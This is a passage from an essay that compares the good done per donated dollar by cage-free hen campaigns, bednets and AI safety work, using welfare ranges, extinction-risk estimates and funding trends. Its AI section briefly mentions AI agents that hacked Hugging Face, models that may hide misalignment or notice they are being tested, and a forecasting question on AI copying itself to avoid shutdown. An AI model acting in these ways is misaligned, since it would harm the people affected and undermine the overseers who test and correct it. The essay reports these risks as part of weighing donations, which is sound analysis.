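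### Other goods, and special concern for humans

Hedonism leaves out much of what people value, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom. If these matter in themselves and hens have little access to them, the human welfare range is larger than the calculation assumes. Rethink Priorities replies that pleasure and pain are still a large part of welfare on most theories, so rejecting hedonism might reduce the animal figures by about two thirds, but not much more. People in severe pain often give up a great deal to end it, which supports this reply.

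In the discussion that followed, Fischer went further, arguing that corporate campaigns would look very good in many calculations even if other goods made the human range 100 times larger. That no longer holds with the donor's figures, because dividing the median by 100 gives 0.0033, the same as the figure based on neuron count, and hen campaigns then do a third as much good as the benchmark.

Another objection is that a hen's pain matters less than a person's because it is a hen's, even if it is just as intense. Most people act as if they believe this. The standard reply is to ask what justifies the difference. If it is intelligence, then newborn babies and people with severe mental disabilities would also matter less, which few people accept. If it is species membership alone, it is hard to explain why someone who turned out to descend from another kind of early human should matter any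 less.

These replies work better against the idea that animals don't matter at all than against a modest preference for one's own species, which many people regard as similar to caring more about one's own family. Valuing a unit of human welfare at three times a hen's still leaves the median estimate well ahead of the bednet benchmark, but valuing it at 50 times a hen's puts the bednets ahead.

### Does animal welfare win even after heavy discounts?

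A well-known argument on the forum in 2023 held that the best animal campaigns do around 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. It assumed that a hen suffers about a third as much as a human would, and that suffering matters enough that relieving it sometimes comes before other goods. With a lead that large, the campaigns would still do more good per dollar if pleasure and pain were only 1% of what matters, or if humans counted 100 times as much as animals.

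The argument depends heavily on how cheap the campaigns were. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, estimated that a dollar spared more than 200 hens from cages and made two years of each hen's life 25% better. That is equal to about 100 full hen-years per dollar. The donor's current figures, with 10 hens, one year and a tenth, give one. So the lead at Rethink Priorities' median is 33 times rather than thousands, and several ordinary discounts can use it up:

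| Discount, applied in turn | DALYs averted by $1 million |
|---|---|
| None: Rethink Priorities' median | 332,000 |
| Only a third of the figure remains after rejecting hedonism | 111,000 |
| Half off, because the review found few missing traits | 55,000 |
| 5 hens per dollar instead of 10 | 28,000 |
| Human welfare counts three times as much | 9,200 |

None of these discounts is extreme, and the first three together still leave hens at nearly three times the benchmark. Adding the fourth brings hens roughly level with it. A donor could just as reasonably assume a larger gain per hen, which would put the estimate far above the benchmark. Hens keep their lead after one heavy discount or a few modest ones, but no longer after discounts as extreme as those in the 2023 argument.

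Open Philanthropy disputed the 1,000-fold figure when the argument appeared. It estimated the gap between the next dollar for animals and the next dollar for people at no more than about tenfold, which it considered within the margin of error. It said the disagreement came from several inputs, not just moral weights, but it didn't publish its numbers.

### A comparison from a single organisation

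One way to reduce differences in method is to take estimates for both areas from the same researchers. Ambitious Impact, which helps people start new charities, estimates the cost-effectiveness of the ideas it recommends. Its original animal figures assumed that every sentient animal had the same welfare range as a human. These are its recommendations up to 2024, after an adjustment that uses Rethink Priorities' median ranges:

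| | Animal welfare, DALYs per dollar | Global health, DALYs per dollar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.204 | 0.0439 | 4.6 |
| Median | 0.189 | 0.0104 | 18 |
| 5th percentile | 0.0411 | 0.00084 | 49 |
| 95th percentile | 0.388 | 0.194 | 2 |

The mean estimates are that $1 million averts 204,000 DALYs through animal charities and 43,900 through global health charities. The median for global health, 10,400 DALYs, is almost exactly the benchmark. A few very promising ideas raise the global health mean, which is why the estimate for animal charities is 18 times as high at the median but less than five times as high at the mean. These are forecasts for charities that did not yet exist, so they are probably more optimistic than estimates for established ones.

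Joey Savoie, Ambitious Impact's chief executive, warned against taking the comparison at face value. Savoie considers the animal estimates far less certain than the health ones, and would divide weaker estimates by more than ten even when they come from the same organisation and use similar methods. This is because, among many uncertain estimates, those that look best often have the largest errors in their favour. Dividing by ten would reduce the animal mean to 0.0204, less than half the global health mean, and the animal median to 0.0189, still nearly twice the global health median.

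How far a donor should mark down the estimate depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose they expected money for hens and bednets to do about equal good, then saw the estimate that hens come out 33 times ahead. If they were as unsure of their expectation as of the estimate, a standard weighted average on a logarithmic scale gives about 6 times. If the estimate's spread on that scale is twice as wide, the average is about 2 times. Starting from equality, the result always stays above 1, so the markdown can put bednets ahead only if the donor already expected them to do more good. That expectation needs a reason, such as the trials behind health programmes or a belief that hens are very unlikely to feel much. But a donor who has already lowered the welfare range for the second reason shouldn't count it again.

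### Animals that nobody meant to affect

Saving people's lives affects animals, because most people eat meat, fish or eggs. Suppose each extra year of human life adds one year of life for a farmed chicken whose welfare is halfway between neutral and the worst possible. At Rethink Priorities' median welfare range for chickens, that chicken's suffering offsets about 0.17 DALYs of each year saved, which lowers the benchmark from 10,000 DALYs to 8,300. Six such chickens per person would cancel the benefit. At a welfare range of 1%, one chicken per person would lower the benchmark by only 50 DALYs.

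The true number depends on where the survivors live and how rich they become. People in the poorest countries eat few farmed animals, but a child saved now may live through decades of rising incomes. Parents may also have fewer children when more of them survive, so the population would grow by less than the number of lives saved. These factors matter little for the choice between hens and nets, because the deduction is large only for a donor who gives chickens a high welfare range, and that donor already has good reason to choose the hens. They do matter for whether such a donor should count bednets as good at all.

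Cage-free reforms also affect wild animals. Hens outside cages move more and need slightly more feed, perhaps 4%. Growing it takes more cropland, which changes how many insects, worms and other small animals live in the soil. In *Chicken welfare reforms may be beneficial or harmful* (2025), Grilo estimated that cage-free reforms change the welfare of wild arthropods, such as insects and mites, about 3.4 times as much as they improve the welfare of hens. The change could be good or bad, because more cropland may mean fewer soil animals and nobody knows whether their lives are worth living.

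Even the effect on land is unclear. *Chicken welfare reforms may impact soil ants and termites* starts from the extra feed the reforms require, which means more cropland. But in the 2026 discussion of the cross-cause fund, Grilo acknowledged that higher prices might lead people to eat fewer eggs, and cited an estimate in which cropland falls. Grilo argues that nobody knows whether the reforms do more good than harm, and that research on soil animals should come first.

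Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities answered that the fund's model leaves out indirect effects because the team has no framework for treating them evenly across all causes and is deeply uncertain about their size and direction. Grilo objected that the same model includes effects on humanity more than 500 years from now. Duffy replied that researchers have established ways to model extinction risk and broadly agree that preventing extinction is good, but have neither established methods nor broad agreement for soil animals.

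That is a reasonable basis for building a model, but it doesn't show that the effects are small. A donor can't avoid them by choosing bednets either, since the people the nets save also need food and farmland.

Fischer has offered a reason to give the smallest animals little weight. There is fairly rich evidence that fruit flies feel something, but nothing comparable for mites or springtails, whose brains are ten to a hundred times smaller than those of many insects. Fischer suspects that the probability of sentience drops sharply around that brain size, and wants to do actual good rather than good only in expectation. This removes most soil animals from the calculation, but ants and termites are harder to dismiss. Grilo pointed out that a desert ant has about 90,000 neurons, close to the fruit fly's roughly 92,500.

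## Estimating what AI safety does for people alive today

If AI killed everyone, the dead would include everyone now living. A donor can therefore compare AI safety with bednets without giving any weight to future generations:

life-years saved = reduction in the probability of extinction × people alive × years each has left

About 8 billion people are alive, with roughly 40 years left on average, so they would lose about 320 billion life-years if humanity went extinct. For simplicity, we count one life-year as one DALY. At the benchmark's rate, $1 billion averts 10 million DALYs. To match that, $1 billion for AI safety must cut the probability of extinction by 10 million ÷ 320 billion, or about 0.003 percentage points. The donor's $1 million must cut it by a thousandth of that, or about 1 in 32 million.

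It is hard to judge whether that is a lot to ask without knowing how large the risk is to begin with:

| Probability that AI causes extinction | Share of that risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 3 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 32 |
| 1% | 1 in 320 |
| 10% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 20% | 1 in 6,400 |

In every row, the $1 billion has to reduce the risk by 0.003 percentage points. This is easier when the risk is larger, because work that removes a thousandth of the risk then removes more percentage points.

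The formula assumes that the catastrophe would come soon. If it came 20 years from now, people alive today would lose about half as many years, and the $1 billion would have to cut the risk by twice as much. By 2100, most of them would have died of other causes. Many forecasts give the probability of a catastrophe by 2100, and using them in the formula overstates what people alive today stand to lose if much of the risk falls late in the century.

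Preventing smaller disasters adds little to the estimate. A disaster that killed a million people would mean the loss of about 40 million life-years, so $1 billion would have to cut its probability by 25 percentage points to match the benchmark. Almost all the value in this comparison therefore comes from preventing disasters that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people.

### Why informed people disagree about the risk

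The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out why estimates differ so much. The project followed a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

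For the follow-up, the institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by people at Open Philanthropy and in the wider effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy also paid for the study. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read, debated and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

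Participants' estimates hardly moved during the debate. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's from 25% to 20%. The definition included a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive for a million years, which for anyone now living is nearly as bad as extinction. Some of the movement had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

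Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they probably hadn't misunderstood each other. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, and both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work.

The worried group and the sceptics disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

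This disagreement reflected different habits of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems actually doing dangerous things.

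The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. They also calculated that, for a sceptic who started at 1%, a worrying answer to a typical good question would raise the estimate to about 3.4%, and a reassuring one would lower it to about 0.4%. For the donor, the worrying answer would mean that $1 billion must remove about 1 in 1,100 of the risk instead of 1 in 320. That difference matters, but it is small compared with the gap between the two groups.

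The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time. But a catastrophe in 2450 wouldn't kill anyone alive today, so this agreement doesn't help us estimate what AI safety does for people living now.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common each view is. It does suggest that a few more hours of reading are unlikely to settle the matter for a donor. A donor who can't decide between the two groups can average their estimates. Giving equal weight to 20% and 0.12% produces about 10%, which is half the worried group's estimate but more than 80 times the sceptics'. Even a donor who is 90% confident in the sceptics gets about 2%. At that level, $1 billion has to remove 1 part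 in 670 of the risk.

### What surveys and tests show in late 2026

Other surveys of AI researchers have produced fairly high estimates of existential risk. The survey group AI Impacts ran its main survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that the median estimate in the 2023 round, which had more than 2,500 respondents, was 5% or 10% depending on the question.

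People are bad at putting numbers on unlikely events, though. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents had to give a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they had to give odds.

Newer surveys reveal more about experts' concern than about their estimates of extinction risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe in that survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and neither would affect the donor's calculation much. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development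 of the most advanced systems. Researchers could favour that whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

Surveys about the speed of AI progress are easy to misread too. The *Introducing LEAP* discussion is about a newer panel of experts run by the same forecasting institute. Its members predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected.

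Individual researchers have become more outspoken. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon of the AI company Anthropic publicly warned about human extinction, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects this and other estimates, including one of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

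These people know a lot about AI, but they may have chosen their jobs because they were already worried. The estimates also don't measure the same thing. Irving gave no date, Williams attached a condition, and losing control of AI wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whose own figure is 10% to 20%, calls all such numbers wild guesses.

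Tests of actual AI systems are stronger evidence, though they mostly concern the present. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, hidden and widespread misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what people intend. It also said this could be wrong if the models have hidden abilities, if they notice more often than Anthropic thinks that they are being tested, or if abilities change suddenly as models grow. According to a reader's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

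In October, METR researchers reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing.

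METR had more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Neither review found AI escaping human control, which is a fair point for sceptics. But if today's models are safe mostly because they can't do enough damage, that safety won't last as they improve. The reviews are therefore a reason to take the next decade's risk seriously, though they don't establish whether it is 1% or 20%. They also make it clearer what a donation can fund, since METR accepts donations and a leading company is giving it access.

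### What the main views imply

At one extreme, some people think catastrophe is close to certain unless the world stops building more powerful AI. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the probability at 99.99%. Safety work would then break even very easily, by removing about 1 part in 32,000 of the risk. But someone this pessimistic should also expect most safety projects to fail. A donor with this view would have to look for work that could bring about a halt, and ordinary technical research might be worth very little.

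A larger group thinks the risk is substantial but that safety work can reduce it. This group includes Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, Hubinger, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. This view is the most favourable for a donor because the risk is large and there is a reasonable hope of removing some of it. If the risk is 10%, $1 billion has to remove only 1 part in 3,200 of it.

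The sceptical superforecasters thought the risk was small, but many of them still found it worrying. At their median estimate of 0.12%, spending $1 billion would have to remove 1 part in 38 of the risk. That is demanding, but someone who thinks very little useful safety work exists yet might believe the first few billion dollars could achieve it.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because companies and governments are slow to adopt new tools and change how they work. They think people can keep control of it through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do. They also think existential risk estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, and prefer measures that make society more resilient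 whatever happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure to put into the formula. If their view implies a risk of 0.01%, $1 billion would have to remove nearly a third of that risk to match bednets, which seems unachievable. A donor who agrees with them could still support AI safety to prevent fraud, cyberattacks or accidents, but would have to estimate those benefits separately, and bednets would be hard to beat.

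AI systems now help improve AI code and algorithms, which makes the slow version of this story less convincing but doesn't refute it. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that such results don't in themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration. If adoption is slow, rapid progress inside AI companies may also take years to reach power grids, armies and laboratories. The weakness of this argument is that a dangerous AI system might be able to do harm without being adopted.

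### How much a dollar changes the risk

A donor who is sure the risk is 10% still needs to know how far money can reduce it. Suppose $1 million pays a small team to develop a better way of detecting when an AI system is deceiving its users. If the method has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming standard at the leading companies, and that would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction, the grant cuts the risk by 1 in a million. That averts 320,000 DALYs, or 32 times the benchmark. If each chance is ten times smaller, the grant averts 3,200 DALYs, about a third of the benchmark. Few people could say with confidence which pair of guesses is better.

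The guesses also have to account for what would have happened anyway. An AI company might have paid for the same research, or another team might have found the method a year later. Some safety work could make things worse, for instance by speeding up AI development.

Another approach is to ask what share of the risk the next $1 billion would remove, then give the donor's $1 million a thousandth of the credit. These are the DALYs averted by the $1 million:

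| Risk of extinction | $1 billion removes 1 part in 10,000 | 1 part in 1,000 | 1 part in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 1% | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 10% | 3,200 | 32,000 | 320,000 |

Three of the nine combinations beat the benchmark of 10,000, and two of those assume a 10% risk. The highest result is 10,000 times the lowest, whereas the choice of welfare range for hens made a difference of a factor of 400.

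Few people have published a figure for this. In their 2021 paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and judged that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least one hundredth of that risk. The spending would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, about a third of what the donor needs. This estimate corresponds to the top right cell of the table. They meant both numbers as cautious minimums, and based them on judgement rather than on a study of what past spending had achieved.

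In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that a broader package of measures, against pandemics, nuclear war and AI, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of a disaster killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is 0.00025 percentage points per $1 billion, or about a twelfth of the break-even. But this is an average over a very large programme, most of it not about AI, and the best few projects in it would surely do better.

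So two cautious estimates fall short of the benchmark, though not by much. Taking 10% as the risk and keeping Greaves and MacAskill's 1% gives 32 times the benchmark. Either choice might be reasonable, but the second isn't cautious.

Scaling an estimate up to a larger budget can rule out some of the most optimistic numbers. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for estimates of what donations achieve, such as $10 million cutting the risk that AI causes extinction by 2035 by 0.01% to 0.1%. The numbers only illustrated the format, but they show how easily a small-looking figure can imply enormous returns. If they are percentage points, the donation does 320 to 3,200 times as much good as the benchmark. At the upper figure's rate, $1 billion would remove 10 percentage points, or all of a 10% risk. Perhaps one exceptional organisation could achieve that rate, but the field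 as a whole clearly can't. If the figures instead mean a share of a 10% risk, the results are ten times smaller, so anyone quoting such a number needs to say which they mean.

### How much society should spend

The best-known economic argument for AI safety spending avoids most of these guesses by asking a different question. Jones considers a typical American who cares only about their own life and divides their income between consumption and reducing AI risk. The spending lasts ten years. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The risk depends on spending, x, like this:

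risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly money removes it. Jones starts with a risk of 1% and assumes money can remove half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Jones values the person's life at the usual $10 million, or about 180 times a year's consumption.

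With these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The answer moves a lot when one assumption changes:

| Change to the assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
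| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third. It is zero when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. At a risk of 0.1%, for example, optimal spending in the baseline model is zero.

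The model appears to mistakenly count only one year of lower consumption against the benefits of ten years' spending. By Jones's calculation, removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. If the model counted all ten years of lower consumption, the best choice at the baseline would be to spend nothing, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above roughly 2.4%. Many AI researchers think it is, so there may still be a good case for large public spending, but that case needs a higher risk than the paper assumes.

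Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with another model. They find that even if the risk of an AI catastrophe is about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate it. This estimates how much complete safety would be worth, but leaves open whether spending could achieve it.

### Why this doesn't tell a donor where to give

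*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post, compared Jones's result with actual spending. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The post estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million on AI safety in 2024 and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount.

A commenter objected that GiveWell's charities save a life for about 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. The author agreed but replied that the argument was meant for governments. A government can use the $10 million figure to decide how much to spend, but a donor needs to know how much it costs to save a life.

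With US GDP at about $29 trillion a year, the baseline assumptions in Jones's paper imply that the first $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.000012 percentage points. Across 8 billion people, that saves about 960 lives in expectation, at roughly $1 million each. This is a tenth of the official value of an American life, but 200 times the benchmark's cost per life. The donor's $1 million averts about 38 DALYs, compared with 10,000 through bednets.

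The risk reduction is too small even under more favourable assumptions. Suppose the risk is 10%, enough spending could remove all of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove 99% of it. The first $1 billion would then cut the risk by about 0.0016 percentage points, only half the reduction the donor needs.

That isn't a good reason to reject AI safety, because the model was built to study spending on a vast scale. In its baseline, the thousandth billion dollars does almost as much good as the first, whereas real fields usually have diminishing returns. Suppose instead that every doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. Going from $1 billion to a full year's GDP takes about 15 doublings. If together they remove the same 0.25 percentage points as in the baseline, each one removes about 0.017 points. The next $1 billion would be the first doubling, and it would do more than five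 times as much good as the benchmark.

Both versions give the same effect for spending a year's GDP and differ only in how quickly returns fall. AI safety comes out 260 times worse than bednets in one version and five times better in the other. No experiment has tested either version. A government planning to spend hundreds of billions wouldn't need to care much about what the first billion achieves, but the donor's decision depends mostly on it.

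### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Trazzi asked whether anyone had made such estimates for individual AI safety charities, and people from several funders answered. Michael Dickens, who researches where to donate, said that nobody could estimate a charity's effect on extinction risk with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said rough estimates were possible but would rely on invented numbers that readers would dispute, and that changing those numbers would completely change the results. He still thought more people should try. The main public attempt was a set of models that the forecaster Nuño Sempere made in 2021. An annual review of AI safety charities by a writer known as Larks ended the same year and never quantified their impact.

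Dickens had recently made one such estimate for a project that tests whether AI models take harm to animals into account. A commenter replied that the project had cost about a tenth of what Dickens assumed. Cost is normally easy to estimate, so an error of that size suggests that the other numbers are very uncertain.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and previously at GiveWell, pointed to how fast the field changes. GiveWell can rely on trials that take years. In AI safety, a line of research may come into and go out of fashion within a few years, and a group with ties to one political party may lose most of its influence after an election, so an estimate can be out of date before anyone has finished checking it. Zabel also thought there were fewer small and medium-sized donors who would use the results.

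Other reasons are mostly social. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, said that AI safety is a small field where people share opinions by word of mouth, and that publishing criticism of colleagues takes a thick skin. Large funders also have little to gain from publishing their analyses, because they will have money to give either way and publication exposes them to criticism. This is a problem for the donor because some estimates exist but are hard to get. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates to choose what to recommend. Our donor with $1 million could ask to see them, but someone giving $1,000 probably couldn't.

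Since then, Austin and Marcus Abramovitch have published a cost-effectiveness analysis of YouTube channels about AI safety. This comparison is much easier because the channels do similar work and their audiences can be measured. The analysis can help a donor choose between two channels, but choosing between a channel and bednets also requires some idea of how much a viewer's attention lowers the risk of extinction. In April 2026 Manifund had no other analyses of this kind on the way.

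Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the same discussion that it would be more realistic for an evaluator to state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra million dollars would do if they were true. Donors who put the risk of AI killing everyone at 0.1% and donors who put it at 10% would each get an answer they could use, and both could criticise the estimate of what the charity achieves without first agreeing on the risk.

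## Correcting the estimates for new money and for powerful AI

Estimates of what an extra million dollars achieves go out of date when a field's budget changes, and AI safety's budget has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

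AI may also change what a donation achieves. A child saved by a bednet might later die in an AI catastrophe, and AI might end factory farming before a cage-free campaign produces results. Donors can correct for both possibilities, but only roughly.

### What six times the money does to the next dollar

The simplest assumption is that the marginal return is inversely proportional to spending, so every doubling of the budget does the same amount of good. After a sixfold rise in spending, the next dollar does a sixth as much good as before.

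If a donor puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thought in 2024 that another $1 billion would remove a thousandth of that risk, then by those guesses $1 million would have averted 32,000 DALYs, about three times the bednet benchmark. The same amount would now avert about 5,300, or half the benchmark. Three of the nine combinations of risk and effectiveness in the earlier table beat the benchmark, but only one still does after this cut.

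The cut applies only to estimates that assume the old budget. Greaves and MacAskill's figure dates from 2021, so it probably needs correcting. An estimate made today of what the next $1 billion would do should already account for today's budget, so cutting it to a sixth would count the new money twice.

The sixfold rise is also for only one funder, Coefficient Giving, which supplied a little over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in early 2025. If all other funders together gave as much as Coefficient Giving in 2024 and have kept their giving constant since, the total has grown about 3.5 times. Under the proportional assumption, the donor's $1 million would then avert about 9,200 DALYs, which is close to the benchmark.

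Nobody has measured how fast returns fall in AI safety, but GiveWell's minimum score offers a rare clue from another field. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and projects about $1 billion or more for 2026. Over roughly the same period, the minimum fell from 8 times the cash yardstick to 6. If returns had fallen by the same factor as spending rose, it would have fallen to about 3.3.

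This table applies different rates of decline to the donor's 32,000 DALYs, assuming that spending has risen sixfold:

| How returns fall as spending grows | Return left | DALYs averted by $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to spending | 17% | 5,300 |
| In proportion to its square root | 41% | 13,000 |
| As slowly as GiveWell's minimum | 55% | 18,000 |
| Not at all | 100% | 32,000 |

Returns to extra spending probably diminish faster in AI safety than GiveWell's row implies. GiveWell is a small part of global health spending, and cuts to foreign aid opened new funding gaps just as its budget grew. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in AI safety, a much smaller field, so its extra money uses up the good projects faster.

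### Whether the opportunities have grown as well

A field can absorb six times the money without returns falling if it also has six times as many good projects. Several large grants suggest the field is growing. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch's grant is more than double what it received over the previous four years.

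Demand for the work has grown too. According to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse a July incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A few years ago there was no such incident to investigate, and a safety group would have had much less chance of influencing a leading company.

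But large grants show only that the field can spend the money. The best evidence about returns comes from Hazell, who reported that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff and raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. That counts against a steep fall in returns, but it is a funder's judgement of its own grants, made before most of the research could have proved useful, and the rise in funding in 2026 is larger. If the number of good projects has tripled while funding has grown sixfold, the next dollar does about half as much good as in 2024.

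Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing preventing it from increasing its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has started approving grants faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

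If evaluators are scarce, good projects are probably going unfunded, but another $1 million given to a large funder may sit unspent until its evaluators have time to assess more projects. The donor would do better to find a project that the large funders haven't had time to examine, or to pay for more evaluators. Both are hard for someone outside the field.

Coefficient Giving also argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. This is a good reason for a donor who has already chosen AI safety not to wait. It is a weaker reason to choose AI safety over bednets, because a dollar given in 2024 came even earlier and faced far less competition.

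### AI work that is still short of money

Political advocacy is the clearest funding gap. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. American law bars private foundations like Good Ventures from funding political campaigns and tightly limits their support for lobbying. Individuals can fund both. Research charities have therefore received most of the new money, while groups that lobby for AI laws still report a shortage of money.

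Much of the coming money may have the same bias for a different reason. It will come from people who became rich from an AI company, and they may prefer technical research to campaigns for strict regulation or a halt to AI development. Large funders also tend to avoid politically divisive projects, and they have supported fewer groups outside the United States.

Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' own marginal grant. Applying that multiplier to the donor whose estimate had fallen to 5,300 DALYs would bring the figure back up to between 11,000 and 27,000, ahead of bednets. Coefficient Giving's estimate predates most of the 2026 expansion, and the organisation wants more donors to join it. American donors also usually can't deduct gifts to lobbying groups, so giving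 $1 million to one costs them more. Even so, AI projects differ enough to change the ranking of the causes.

### The money still to come

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that valuation (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund, and it matches shares that employees donate. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

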